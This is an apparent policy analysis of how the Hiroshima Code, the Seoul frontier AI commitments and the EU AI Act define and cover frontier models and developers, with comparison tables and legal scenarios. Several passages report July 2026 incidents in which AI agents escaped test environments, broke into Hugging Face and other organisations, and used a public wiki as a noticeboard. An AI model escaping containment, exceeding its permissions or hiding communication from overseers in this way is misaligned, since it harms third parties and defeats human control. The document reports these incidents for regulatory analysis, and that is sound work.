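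Comparing a model with Google's own models, rather than with the whole industry's, should widen the scope. Google's best model cannot be better than the best in the world, so any Google model that comes close to the world's best also comes close to Google's best. If Google fell behind its competitors, this part of the definition would still cover its leading model, although that model might no longer be frontier AI under the Seoul commitments. This reading is uncertain because the glossary does not define "high-impact capabilities". If Google means the term as the AI Act does, the definition would also involve a comparison with the whole industry.

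Google treats versions of a model as one model if their basic capabilities come mainly from the same large training run, much as the European Commission does. It tests a new frontier model for dangerous capabilities before first releasing it outside the company, except for some low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. It fully assesses later versions only if they have improved enough to undermine its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. Google may also check whether models that are not at the frontier need the full assessment. These checks give it a way to catch dangerous models that its definition misses.

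Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) does not limit its main safety reports to frontier models. Under version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models, including those well behind its best. The report also covers models that Anthropic uses only internally if they could pose significantly greater risks than the models in earlier reports. These include any internal models deployed for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

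Anthropic uses comparisons to decide when a model needs its own analysis between reports. The main trigger is the public deployment of a model significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks Anthropic has already analysed in public. Anthropic made a similar commitment earlier, when it launched Claude Opus 4.5, to report on the risk of sabotage by future frontier models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Both comparisons are with Anthropic's own earlier work, so a competitor's release can't move a model out of scope.

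Amazon's framework seems closer to the structure of the Seoul commitments. In the passage METR quotes, Amazon promises safeguards when tests show that "an Amazon frontier model" has crossed one of the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A model therefore has to count as frontier before the threshold applies. Nvidia takes a more graduated approach, in which the risks it considers depend, according to METR, on a model's capabilities, intended use and level of autonomy. Naver's framework covers loss of control and misuse but, by METR's count, has no capability thresholds.

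### Who should decide what is frontier AI?

These differences support the criticism that companies choose their own scope. Anthropic and Google signed the same definition, but Anthropic's reports cover its small models if the public can use them, while comparable Google models may be outside Google's framework. Nobody has to approve either choice. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter review, welcomed several of Google's changes but criticised the framework for relying on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders. Companies can also change their scope later without anyone's agreement, though the Seoul commitments require them to explain changes of approach in public.

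*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that people often use "frontier AI", "foundation model" and "generative AI" interchangeably. Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues (2026), in *A Frugal AI Framework for India*, found no single agreed definition of frontier AI. Some definitions are based on capability relative to other models, as in the Seoul commitments, while others are based on danger or training compute. A company that refers to its "frontier models" may be using any of these definitions.

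The Seoul definition has the advantage of not going out of date, which matters in a field that changes so quickly. Ravindran and colleagues say that defining the frontier by capability makes it a moving boundary rather than a fixed size or amount of compute. The May 2024 wording applies to the models of December 2026 without amendment, while the EU is still discussing whether to update a compute threshold from 2023.

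That defence doesn't answer the criticism of self-assessment, because a definition can move with the technology whoever applies it. The AI Act, for example, combines a relative standard with a public authority that can overrule the company. The better defence is that the commitments are voluntary, and fewer companies might have signed if a government could decide which of their models were covered. Reputation is also some check on the leading companies, since OpenAI or Google would look ridiculous if it claimed that its newest flagship model was not frontier AI. It is a much weaker check on how a company classifies its second-best model, or on a firm that few journalists follow.

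The Seoul commitments define frontier AI relative to the most advanced models, so a model can drop out of the class as others improve, without becoming any safer. The AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities has the same weakness. A signatory can avoid the problem by assessing every general-purpose model it offers to the public, as Anthropic does in its Risk Reports, whether or not the model is still near the frontier.

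## Which developers and models are covered, and by how many instruments

Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have each filed a Hiroshima report, signed the Seoul commitments and signed the EU's Code of Practice in full. No other company has done all three. The AI Act, however, applies to developers whether or not they have signed or filed anything.

### Eighteen developers compared

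In the table, years and plain "yes" or "no" entries come from documented sources, mostly official lists. "Probably" marks an estimate. The last column gives the number of instruments that cover each developer, counting a probable presence in the EU as coverage by the AI Act. The total excludes the Code of Practice, which is only a way to comply with the Act.

| Developer | Hiroshima report | Signed at Seoul | General-purpose model in the EU | Model above 10^25 FLOP | EU Code of Practice | Instruments |
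|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Probably (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | Yes | 3 |
| Google | 2025, probably 2026 | Yes | Yes | Probably (Gemini 1.0 Ultra) | Yes | 3 |
| OpenAI | 2025, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Probably (GPT-4.5) | Yes | 3 |
| Microsoft | 2025, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Yes | 3 |
| Amazon | 2025 | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Yes | 3 |
| Cohere | 2026 | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Yes | 3 |
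| Mistral AI | No | Yes | Yes | Probably (Mistral Large 2) | Yes | 2 |
| xAI | No | Yes | Yes | Probably (Grok-3) | One chapter | 2 |
| Meta | No | Yes | Probably | Probably (Llama 3.1 405B) | No | 2 |
| Nvidia | No | Yes | Probably | Probably (Nemotron-4 340B) | No | 2 |
| Zhipu AI | No | Yes | Probably | Probably (GLM-4) | No | 2 |
| Naver | No | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | No | 1 or 2 |
| NTT | 2025, 2026 | No | Unknown | Unknown | No | 1 or 2 |
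| Preferred Networks | 2025 | No | Unknown | Unknown | No | 1 or 2 |
| Salesforce | 2025, 2026 | No | Unknown | Unknown | No | 1 or 2 |
| Alibaba | No | No | Probably | Unknown | No | 1 |
| DeepSeek | No | No | Probably | Unknown | No | 1 |
| Xiaomi | No | No | Probably | Unknown | No | 1 |

The Hiroshima column follows the OECD's list of reports as of 30 November 2026. The Seoul column combines the 16 original names in AGORA's copy of the text with the four that MLex reported later. The European Commission's list of Code signatories dates from 9 September 2026.

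The column on the EU market needed more inference. Companies that signed at least one chapter of the Code get a "yes", because the Commission invites providers of general-purpose models to sign it. Meta, Nvidia and the four Chinese developers get a "probably", because they have published model weights that anyone in the EU can download. The available evidence is inconclusive for the remaining four. Salesforce, for example, sells business software in Europe, but if that software runs on other companies' models, those companies would normally be the providers.

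The compute column relies on Epoch AI's list, which ends in about mid-2025. Epoch rates its estimates for the Meta, Nvidia, xAI and Zhipu models in the table as high-precision and the other four as low-precision. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have published compute figures for their 2026 models, so their status has to be inferred from their predecessors. The inference is fairly safe for flagships, since a developer with more hardware than before rarely trains its best model with less compute. It is not safe for smaller models, since Epoch thinks OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini were all likely below the threshold.

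A full signature on the Code of Practice doesn't show that a company has a systemic-risk model either. According to the Commission, the safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models, yet all 21 full signatories signed it. They include Black Forest Labs, a German company known for image generators, and Epoch found no image model above 10^25 FLOP. Microsoft and Amazon therefore remain "unknown". Epoch reviewed Microsoft's recent releases exhaustively but listed none of its models.

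### Counting the overlaps

Of the developers whose Hiroshima reports the OECD first published in April 2025, only Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were also Seoul signatories. Amazon filed a report in October 2025 and Cohere's appeared in October 2026, bringing the number of developers in both groups to six. Counting only the 2026 reports would give five, because Amazon has not yet filed under the new version of the framework.

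The full lists, including organisations that are not in the table above, overlap as follows:

| List or combination | Organisations |
|---|---|
| Hiroshima reports | 44 |
| Seoul commitments | 20 |
| EU Code of Practice, in full | 21 |
| Hiroshima and Seoul | 6 |
| Hiroshima and the EU Code | 6 |
| Seoul and the EU Code | 8 |
| All three | 6 |
| At least one | 71 |

The same six companies are on all three lists, and no other organisation on the Hiroshima list is on either of the others. Two more companies, IBM and Mistral AI, signed both the Seoul commitments and the EU Code of Practice. xAI signed the Seoul commitments but only one chapter of the EU Code, so it is not counted as signing both. The remaining 63 organisations are on one list only.

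The overlap is small partly because most of the 63 have no reason to be on the other lists. A school or the Paris metro, for example, can file a Hiroshima report but has no frontier AI to make commitments about at Seoul. Developers with large training runs are a fairer test of overlap, because all three instruments were mainly written for them. The 33 models that Epoch estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train came from 12 developers. Nine of the 12 signed the Seoul commitments, four signed the EU Code in full, and three (Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) have filed a Hiroshima report. ByteDance, Huawei and Saudi Aramco are on none of the lists.

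The number of signatures on the EU Code has apparently fallen. Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign in August 2025, but the Commission's list of September 2026 has 21 names plus xAI. The Commission does not explain the difference on its page. The number of signatures is a poor indication of how many companies the AI Act covers.

### The information requests of August 2026

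The AI Office's first formal requests for information give a better idea of how widely the Commission applies the Act. Mondaq dates them to 29 August 2026, while Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, gives 24 August. The earlier date is more likely, because in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. Mondaq's date may come from her LinkedIn post about the requests the following weekend, which Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports.

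The AI Office sent two sets of questions. One set, on safety, covered how developers protect their models against theft, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. The other, on copyright and training data, went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training content or had not answered informal questions.

Reports disagree on how many companies received each set. Euractiv and Mondaq put the number for the copyright set alone at more than 30. Boursorama reports that the Commission confirmed a total of more than 30 across both subjects. Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems*, a Reuters report, says that more than 30 received questions about safety. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen said in October that about ten companies received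 the safety set and about 20 received the copyright set. Her breakdown is probably the best guide, since it roughly matches the Commission's total.

On any of these counts, the Commission contacted more companies than have signed the Code. If more than 30 received requests and only 22 have signed any part of the Code, at least nine recipients are not signatories. The number is probably higher, because the Commission aimed its copyright questions at developers that had not been cooperating.

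The safety set is the closest thing to a public count of systemic-risk providers. Mätzler confirms that these providers received additional questions about Article 55, which contains the heavier duties. The figure of "about ten" is more likely too low than too high, because Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had not questioned every provider and was already in close contact with some. It is also close to the 12 developers on Epoch's list, although some of those may not offer their models in the EU.

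The Commission did not initially name any recipients. On 9 October, cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them. Virkkunen confirmed the same week that Chinese companies had also received requests but did not name them, so the table still marks Alibaba, DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Zhipu as "probably". A request is a first step that can lead to an investigation. It does not prove that a company has broken the law or that its model is in the systemic-risk class.

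The Commission still depends on what providers tell it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which several civil society groups, researchers and members of the European Parliament argue that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They say the EU should build the capacity to verify these declarations, including claims about compute. Until it does, the Commission's own version of the table may have some "unknown" entries.

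### A current flagship from OpenAI or Anthropic

The newest flagship model from either company falls under all three instruments. Both companies have filed Hiroshima reports in both rounds. Their best models are among "the most advanced" on any reading of that phrase, which also makes them frontier AI under the Seoul commitments.

Neither company appears to have disclosed its training compute, so the models' status under the AI Act has to be inferred. Epoch's speculative estimate for Claude Opus 4, from 2025, is 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. A successor would have to use less than a fifteenth of that to fall below the 10^25 threshold. A model below the threshold would still be in the systemic-risk class if it matched the most advanced models, because compute only creates a presumption. Both companies have also signed the Code's safety chapter.

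The Act adds a regulator that can keep asking these companies questions, and nobody has a comparable power under the Hiroshima Code or the Seoul commitments. In November, according to a Rapporteur article that Uuk summarises, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent safety incidents. The Commission wanted to know how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result.

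### Meta

Meta signed the Seoul commitments and has published a safety framework. It has not filed a Hiroshima report, and Soares noted that it has not signed the EU Code of Practice.

Meta's refusal to sign the Code has a limited effect. The Commission says that xAI, which signed only one chapter, will have to use "alternative adequate means" to show that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. Meta has to do the same for all of its duties. It loses the lighter paperwork and greater legal certainty that the Commission offers to signatories, and has to persuade the AI Office that its methods are good enough.

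Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the threshold, so publishing the weights doesn't exempt it from any of these duties. Meta has until August 2027 to comply for this model, but would get no such delay for a model from a new pre-training run.

Both Meta and OpenAI are thus bound by the Act, and whether a developer is covered by two instruments or three matters less than it seems from the table. Meta could abandon its Seoul commitments without legal consequences under any of the three instruments, but to avoid the AI Act it would have to keep its models off the EU market.

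### A Chinese developer outside both voluntary instruments

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Xiaomi have neither filed a Hiroshima report nor signed the Seoul commitments. The reasons probably differ between the two. The OECD accepts Hiroshima reports only from organisations based in eligible jurisdictions, and China does not appear to meet any of the conditions, so Chinese developers may be unable to file one. The Seoul commitments have no such barrier, and the Chinese developers Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI have signed them.

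Under the AI Act, a developer's home country makes no difference once its model is on the EU market. DeepSeek's obligations under it depend mainly on compute. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train, a third of the threshold. If a new model used the same amount, had no high-impact capabilities and came with a licence that met the Act's conditions, DeepSeek would need only a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. The larger set of August requests concerns these two requirements.

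If the new model instead took four times as much compute as V3, or 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, DeepSeek would have to notify the Commission and take on the heavier duties, and the licence would no longer reduce them. Outsiders can calculate whether a model exceeds the threshold only if the developer publishes the number of active parameters and training tokens, as DeepSeek did for V3.

The Commission would also find it harder to enforce its decisions against such a developer. As a last resort it can, according to Mondaq, restrict a model's availability in the EU, but people who have already downloaded the weights would still have them.

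### Mistral Large 4

Mistral AI's 2026 model Mistral Large 4 has 49 billion active parameters. Rearranging the short compute formula gives the number of training tokens at which it would reach the threshold:

D = 10^25 / (6 × 49 × 10^9) ≈ 3.4 × 10^13

That is about 34 trillion tokens, more than twice the 15.6 trillion that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Training on that many is possible, since one of the small models in the Commission's annex was trained on 36 trillion.

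Pre-training doesn't have to reach the threshold alone, because later training counts too. If Mistral counts the compute for producing attempts in reinforcement learning as well as for training on them, and trains on every attempt, each token adds about 3.9 × 10^11 FLOP (eight operations per active parameter). The more pre-training the model has had, the less reinforcement learning it needs to cross the line:

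| Pre-training tokens | Pre-training compute | Further tokens of reinforcement learning to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion | 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP | 14 trillion |
| 20 trillion | 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 11 trillion |
| 25 trillion | 7.4 × 10^24 FLOP | 7 trillion |
| 30 trillion | 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 3 trillion |

Without a published token count, the model's status is unknown, but it could well be below the threshold. If it is, the Act would presume that Mistral's older model, Mistral Large 2 from 2024, poses systemic risk, since Epoch estimates that it took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, but would not presume this of the newer and presumably better model.

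Exceeding the AI Act's compute threshold would change less for Mistral than this suggests. Mistral has signed the full Code, so it has already accepted a method for meeting the heavier duties, and it has signed the Seoul commitments, which apply regardless of compute. Above the threshold, it would mainly have to notify the Commission and accept the heavier duties as law. It also could not use the open-source exemptions, even if it published the weights under a qualifying licence.

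### Several lists in one company

A company under all three instruments has to work out separately for each one which of its AI is covered. Tern Labs, the invented company from Toronto, signed at Seoul and now sells its model in Paris. Suppose that it also decides to follow the Hiroshima Code. Its compliance staff might draw up something like this:

| Tern's AI | Hiroshima Code | AI Act | Seoul commitments |
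|---|---|---|---|
| Next flagship, still in training | Covered from the design stage | Notification once Tern knows the model will exceed 10^25 FLOP; most other duties later | Covered "as appropriate" |
| Current flagship | Covered | Covered, with the heavier duties | Covered |
| Assistant app built on the flagship | Covered | The model inside is covered; separate rules apply to the app | Covered as a system |
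| Flagship from two years ago, still on sale | Doubtful | Covered, with the heavier duties unless Tern rebuts the presumption | Tern decides |
| Small chatbot model, 5 × 10^23 FLOP | Covered only on the broad reading | Covered, with ordinary duties | Not covered |

The lists also differ in what counts as an entry. The Commission treats all versions that Tern develops from one large pre-training run as one model. Under the Seoul commitments, Tern may need separate entries for the model and for an app whose search and coding tools make it more capable. A Hiroshima report can describe the whole company without listing any models.

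The lists are also updated on different schedules. Tern has two weeks to notify the Commission when a model meets the threshold. The OECD invites organisations to update their reports once a year, and the Seoul signatories set no interval for updates.

Within the EU, Tern at least deals with one regulator, the AI Office, for both its model and its app. Mondaq explains that the AI Office supervises AI systems built by the same provider as the underlying model, while national authorities supervise most others. If a Paris firm built its own app on Tern's model, the firm would usually answer to a French authority for the app, and Tern would still answer to the AI Office for the model.

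For the current flagship, this double coverage is mostly harmless repetition. Tern can run one set of tests for dangerous capabilities and use the results in its documentation for the AI Office, its Seoul safety framework and its Hiroshima report. The repetition takes staff time, but it may also help, because outsiders can use the public documents to check whether Tern describes the same risks consistently.

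Tern can't use one document for everything, though. The OECD publishes each Hiroshima report in full and tells organisations to leave out confidential information, but the AI Office may need that information. The OECD also states that a report does not imply compliance with other frameworks or equivalence to them.

Differences in which models the instruments cover can also be harmless. The AI Act imposes duties for the small chatbot model and the Seoul commitments impose none, but the commitments don't stop Tern from testing it. A company that applies the strictest requirement on any of its lists will usually satisfy the others.

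### When the answers conflict

Conflicts arise when two instruments depend on the same fact and a company gains from giving a different answer under each. The AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities and the Seoul definition of frontier AI both depend on whether a model matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Suppose Tern tells the Commission that a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP falls short of this standard, while its Seoul framework lists the model as frontier AI. Unless the two documents refer to different dates, at least one is wrong, and the Commission could cite the framework when it rejects Tern's argument.

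Tern might reply that it applies its framework to weaker models as a precaution. That would be a good answer if Tern had written that in the framework. Otherwise, its caution under the Seoul commitments would have weakened its case under the EU AI Act, and its lawyers might advise it to call fewer models "frontier" in future. Companies can avoid this by stating separately in their frameworks which models they test and which they believe match the most advanced.

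The difference between models and systems can also produce conflicting answers. Suppose Tern connects a mid-range model, trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, to tools, and the resulting app is as capable as the best models on the market. The app is frontier AI under the Seoul commitments, so Tern has promised not to deploy it if the risks stay above Tern's thresholds. Under the AI Act, the model on its own may trigger only ordinary duties. If the app then helps somebody break into a hospital's network, the incident involves frontier AI under the Seoul commitments, but the Act's duty for systemic-risk providers to report serious incidents may not apply.

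The most serious conflict so far is over when coverage begins. In July 2026, AI agents built on OpenAI models escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. The Hiroshima Code recommends precautions from the design stage onwards, and the Seoul signatories promised to assess risks before deployment, so both instruments clearly apply to models in testing. It is uncertain whether the AI Act does, as Euronews pointed out in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), its report on the EU's investigation. Virkkunen told Reuters that the Act covers a model's whole lifecycle, but the exception for research models may exclude these tests.

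The three instruments don't conflict here, since OpenAI or Anthropic could satisfy all of them by containing a model during tests. But the companies could accept that they had promised to control these models and still deny that the Commission has any power over them. The escapes could lead to fines if the Commission is right, but would be at most breaches of voluntary promises if the companies are right.

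## Models and developers that fall between the definitions

The three definitions best fit a powerful general-purpose model that its developer sells openly under its own name. They fit less well when the developer keeps the model in-house, shares it with only a few partners, lets other firms build on it, trains it for a single field, or stays out of the European market.

### Models in testing and models for internal use

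Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" that comes before a developer places a model on the market or puts a system into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes research models that are not yet on the market.

A developer that doesn't sell a model may still let its own engineers write code with it every day, which is internal use rather than testing. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), an early Q&A based on recital 97, explains that a model normally counts as on the market once its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. The exception for internal use applies only if the use is purely internal and not essential to a product or service for third parties, does not affect people's rights, and does not involve a systemic-risk model. Andrš (2026),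 in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise warns companies not to assume that models they never release are outside the Act.

The Commission was less explicit in its 2025 guidelines. It gave internal use as an example of placing a model on the market when the use is essential to a product or service or affects the rights of people in the EU, but it did not repeat that systemic-risk models can't use the exception. *Are you a GPAI model provider*, a guide by the law firm Weil, also mentions only essential services and individual rights. A company with a systemic-risk model that relied on either document could get its legal position wrong. It could still defend that position in court, because recitals help judges interpret a law but can't create duties that the articles don't contain.

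The Commission's view of a model's lifecycle is hard to reconcile with Article 2(8). In its guidelines, the Commission treats the lifecycle as starting with the large pre-training run, and expects providers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks continuously from then on. Read literally, this gives a provider duties for a model that nobody outside the company has seen, during activities that Article 2(8) excludes. Perhaps the duties depend on whether the developer later sells the model. A developer planning to sell a model should then assess its risks from pre-training onwards, but the Commission could enforce this only once the model is on the market. A developer that never sold the model would have no duties for it, except perhaps to notify the Commission that its training compute would exceed 10^25 FLOP.

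The lifecycle rule matters more when an earlier version is already on the market, because an unreleased version from the same pre-training run then counts as a later stage of the same model. Article 2(8) would be little help to the developer, who would no longer be testing the model before its release.

Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) argues that the Act applies once a system is deployed, even if only within the company. On this reading, the Act covers a system that staff in the EU use for their work, but not pre-training, post-training or experiments. To the objection that the Act mentions "putting into service" only for systems, not for general-purpose models, Apollo, which studies the risks of advanced AI, replies that leading developers rarely use a model on its own. They connect it to tools and give it permissions, which makes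 it part of a system, and under recital 97 the model then counts as being on the market.

Apollo accepts one exception, in Article 2(6), for models and systems that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research. It reads this exception narrowly, by comparison with EU chemicals law, where scientific research means controlled, laboratory-scale work that is not aimed at developing a product. On this reading, an AI company that uses an unreleased model to help build its next commercial one would not qualify.

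These distinctions affect whether the EU AI Act covers the models involved in the July 2026 incident, in which AI agents escaped from an internal OpenAI evaluation and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Arnold and Llerena (2026) note in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful model that OpenAI had not released. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market, testing it was no longer the pre-market testing that Article 2(8) excludes from the Act. The unreleased model fits that exclusion much better. Even Apollo's fairly broad reading of the Act would not cover it, unless OpenAI was also using it for ordinary work or had built it from the same pre-training run as a model on sale.

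Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required OpenAI to report this incident but may not require developers to report future ones. One reason for the difference would be that this incident involved a released model. If only unreleased models escape next time, the duty to report is much more doubtful.

Two other arguments would bring the unreleased model under the Act, but both are weak. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* points out that the exclusion doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions. But OpenAI had planned a test in a closed environment, and an escape doesn't obviously turn it into a different kind of test. The Commission official said that the Act applies once an escaped model affects the EU market. This fits the Act's purpose but not its wording, because placing a model on the market means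 supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, and agents that break into a company are not supplying the model.

OpenAI and Anthropic have cooperated with the Commission, but this doesn't show that either accepts its view of testing. Commission officials said that both companies told them about their incidents before the public knew, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (The Indian Express). Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cites a Euronews report that the AI Office found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient and then sent formal requests, partly about whether models run in environments they can't break out of. The Commission also confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about agents that used a German wiki for developers as a noticeboard (ABC Color, *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras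 el uso de una web*, 2026). Both companies may have other reasons to cooperate. They are providers of other models, and the Commission can fine a company just for refusing an information request, as Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is a simpler case because, as far as is known, it has stayed inside the company. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release after internal safety tests. The version number suggests that OpenAI may have built it from the same pre-training run as GPT-6 Astra, which it had begun to release that month, but OpenAI does not appear to have confirmed this. The model's status under the AI Act depends on facts that outsiders don't have:

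| What OpenAI did | Likely position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Built it from the same run as a model on the EU market | Covered, as a later stage of that model |
| Built it from a new run and only tested it | Not covered, because of Article 2(8) |
| Built it from a new run and let staff in the EU use it for their work | Probably covered, because systemic-risk models can't use the internal exception |
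| Built it from a new run and let only staff outside the EU use it | Probably not covered, because nothing links it to the EU market |

The two voluntary instruments avoid most of this because both cover development as well as release. According to the text in AGORA, the Seoul signatories also promised robust security for "unreleased model weights". GPT-6.1 Astra is almost certainly frontier AI, and the signatories said they would shelve a model that can't be made safe enough. The Hiroshima Code covers the model too, but its call for transparency reports applies to significant new releases, so a shelved model would not need one. The Seoul text comes closest to this case because it directly addresses training and unreleased weights.

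The EU deliberately excluded research, and there are good reasons for it. Developers train many models that fail or that they use only to learn something, and a university shouldn't have to document each one for a regulator. The AI Office also has limited staff. A Commission official told Soares that 38 people work in its AI safety team and 34 in its regulation and compliance team. Checking every experiment would leave them less time for the models that millions of people use.

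But this defence is weaker for a company testing one of the most capable models in the world. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that a model can cause harm even if its developer never deploys it externally, so independent auditors should look at internal deployment too. Zhang Ying, in Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), calls the market trigger a structural gap and thinks legislators had a finished, static model in mind. She expects future laws to recognise "quasi-providers", with duties such as isolating networks and reporting security incidents while they train and evaluate models. She seems right about the gap. Legislators excluded systemic-risk models from the exception for internal use, so they evidently did not want powerful models to escape the rules just because nobody sells them. They probably didn't foresee that a model could attack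 another company during a test.

### Models released to a few partners

Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as its most capable model for coding and agentic tasks. Because such a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, Anthropic gave access only to vetted partners through Project Glasswing. According to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*, the aim was to reduce misuse and give defenders time to prepare.

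A limited release can still place a model on the EU market. The AI Act requires only a first commercial supply there, not a public launch or a minimum number of customers. One of the Commission's examples is copying a model onto a customer's own infrastructure, which can involve a single customer. Giving one bank in Frankfurt access to check its own software would therefore probably be enough, and a model as capable as Mythos Preview would then be in the systemic-risk class.

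Anthropic could reply that its partners are only helping to test the model. This would be more convincing if they were reporting the model's faults to Anthropic than if they were using the model to repair their own software. Even if they were reporting faults, testing on a bank's live systems might count as testing in real-world conditions, which Article 2(8) does not exclude from the Act.

It is unclear whether any of the partners used Mythos Preview in the EU. If none did, the model would be outside Chapter V unless a partner built it into a product for the EU market. If an American software company used Mythos Preview to find a flaw in a program and then sent the corrected version to its customers in Europe, they would receive the result of using the model, but not the model itself. Article 2(1) of the Act, as adopted, extends to AI systems whose output people use in the EU, but it has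 no such rule for general-purpose models.

A developer could therefore stay outside the Act by excluding European partners from a limited release. European banks and hospitals would then be the last to benefit from a tool meant to protect them. There is no sign that Anthropic chose its partners for this reason, and it has signed the full Code of Practice.

When a developer releases a model only to selected partners, all outside the EU, the Seoul commitments come closest to covering the release, because they apply wherever a signatory deploys frontier AI and don't distinguish between public and private releases. The Hiroshima Code also applies, though it isn't clear whether such a release is a "significant new release" that needs a transparency report.

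The gap looks like a side effect of the Act's territorial rule. Mondaq notes that the EU's own guidance on reducing systemic risk suggests staged access and vetted use. Recommending such a cautious release to providers would make little sense if it took them outside the Act's scope.

### Agents built on another company's model

Suppose a firm in Lyon pays for access to a general-purpose model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The firm doesn't train the model further, but it adds a web browser, a program for running code, and a memory for long tasks, and lets many copies of the model work together. The resulting agent can do things that the model couldn't do in a chat window, including some that otherwise only the leading models can do.

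Under the one-third rule, the firm would become the provider of a modified model after using about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP for further training, but it has used none. The Commission's underlying principle is broader because it refers to significant changes in capabilities. However, it concerns changes to the model, and the firm hasn't altered any parameters. The original developer is still the model's provider, and the Lyon firm is the provider of an AI system.

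The Lyon firm therefore has to follow the rules for systems. These include transparency duties if the agent talks to people or generates content. If it sorts job applications, the postponed high-risk requirements will apply too. But nobody has to check whether a general office agent could help someone break into a computer network. The duty to assess systemic risks applies only to providers of models in the systemic-risk class. The original developer's model is not in that class, and the firm is not a model provider.

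The Commission could designate the underlying model as posing systemic risk, since autonomy and access to tools are among the criteria in Annex XIII. That would give duties to the original developer, which may never have seen the tools, rather than to the firm that added them. In justifying the one-third rule, the Commission argued that an original provider can't reasonably foresee how a large modification changes a model's systemic risk. The same may be true of an unusual combination of tools, even though adding them takes no training compute.

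The European Commission acknowledges that the law doesn't define AI agents and that people use the term for different things. It describes an agent as something that takes in information from its environment and acts on it, which could cover anything from a chatbot that looks up train times to a system that runs for days.

The Seoul definition describes the Lyon agent best because it includes systems. But the commitments would apply to the firm only if it signed them, and few companies that build on other people's models have. If the original developer is a signatory and its model is frontier AI, it has promised to consider foreseeable use and misuse, which should include use with common tools. The Hiroshima Code is a more realistic option for the Lyon firm, since application developers can report under it.

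Legislators separated models from systems on purpose, usually with good reason. Far more firms build products than train large models, and most of the firms building products couldn't afford to test for dangerous capabilities. The original developer can run these tests once for all of them and can cut off a customer that misuses the model. Liability law applies separately, so a victim may be able to claim compensation from the Lyon firm even if the firm has no duties under Chapter V.

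These arguments work less well for open-weight models, because a developer can't cut off a firm that has downloaded the weights. They also depend on most of the danger being in the model. Brundage and colleagues argue that risk comes instead from the interaction of software systems, hardware and the way a company governs them. If tools keep adding as much capability as a new round of training would, the model-system distinction will leave out more of what matters.

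### Specialised models that may be dangerous

A model that designs proteins can help researchers develop medicines, and a sufficiently good one might also help somebody design a toxin, even if it can't write poetry or answer questions about tax. But the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model depends on the range of tasks it can perform.

Such a narrow model stays outside Chapter V however much compute is used to train it. The Commission cannot designate it either, because designation applies only to general-purpose models. A chatbot with high-impact capabilities therefore needs an assessment of biological risks even if its advice on proteins is poor, while a specialised model that is much better at designing proteins does not.

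Many biological models are also excluded because Article 2(6) exempts models that a developer builds and puts into service solely for scientific research. Apollo Research says models for purely scientific experiments, such as simulating the behaviour of a fruit fly, are likely examples. A university's protein model would probably qualify for the exemption. A drug company's version might not, because its purpose is to develop products, but it could still be too specialised to fall under Chapter V.

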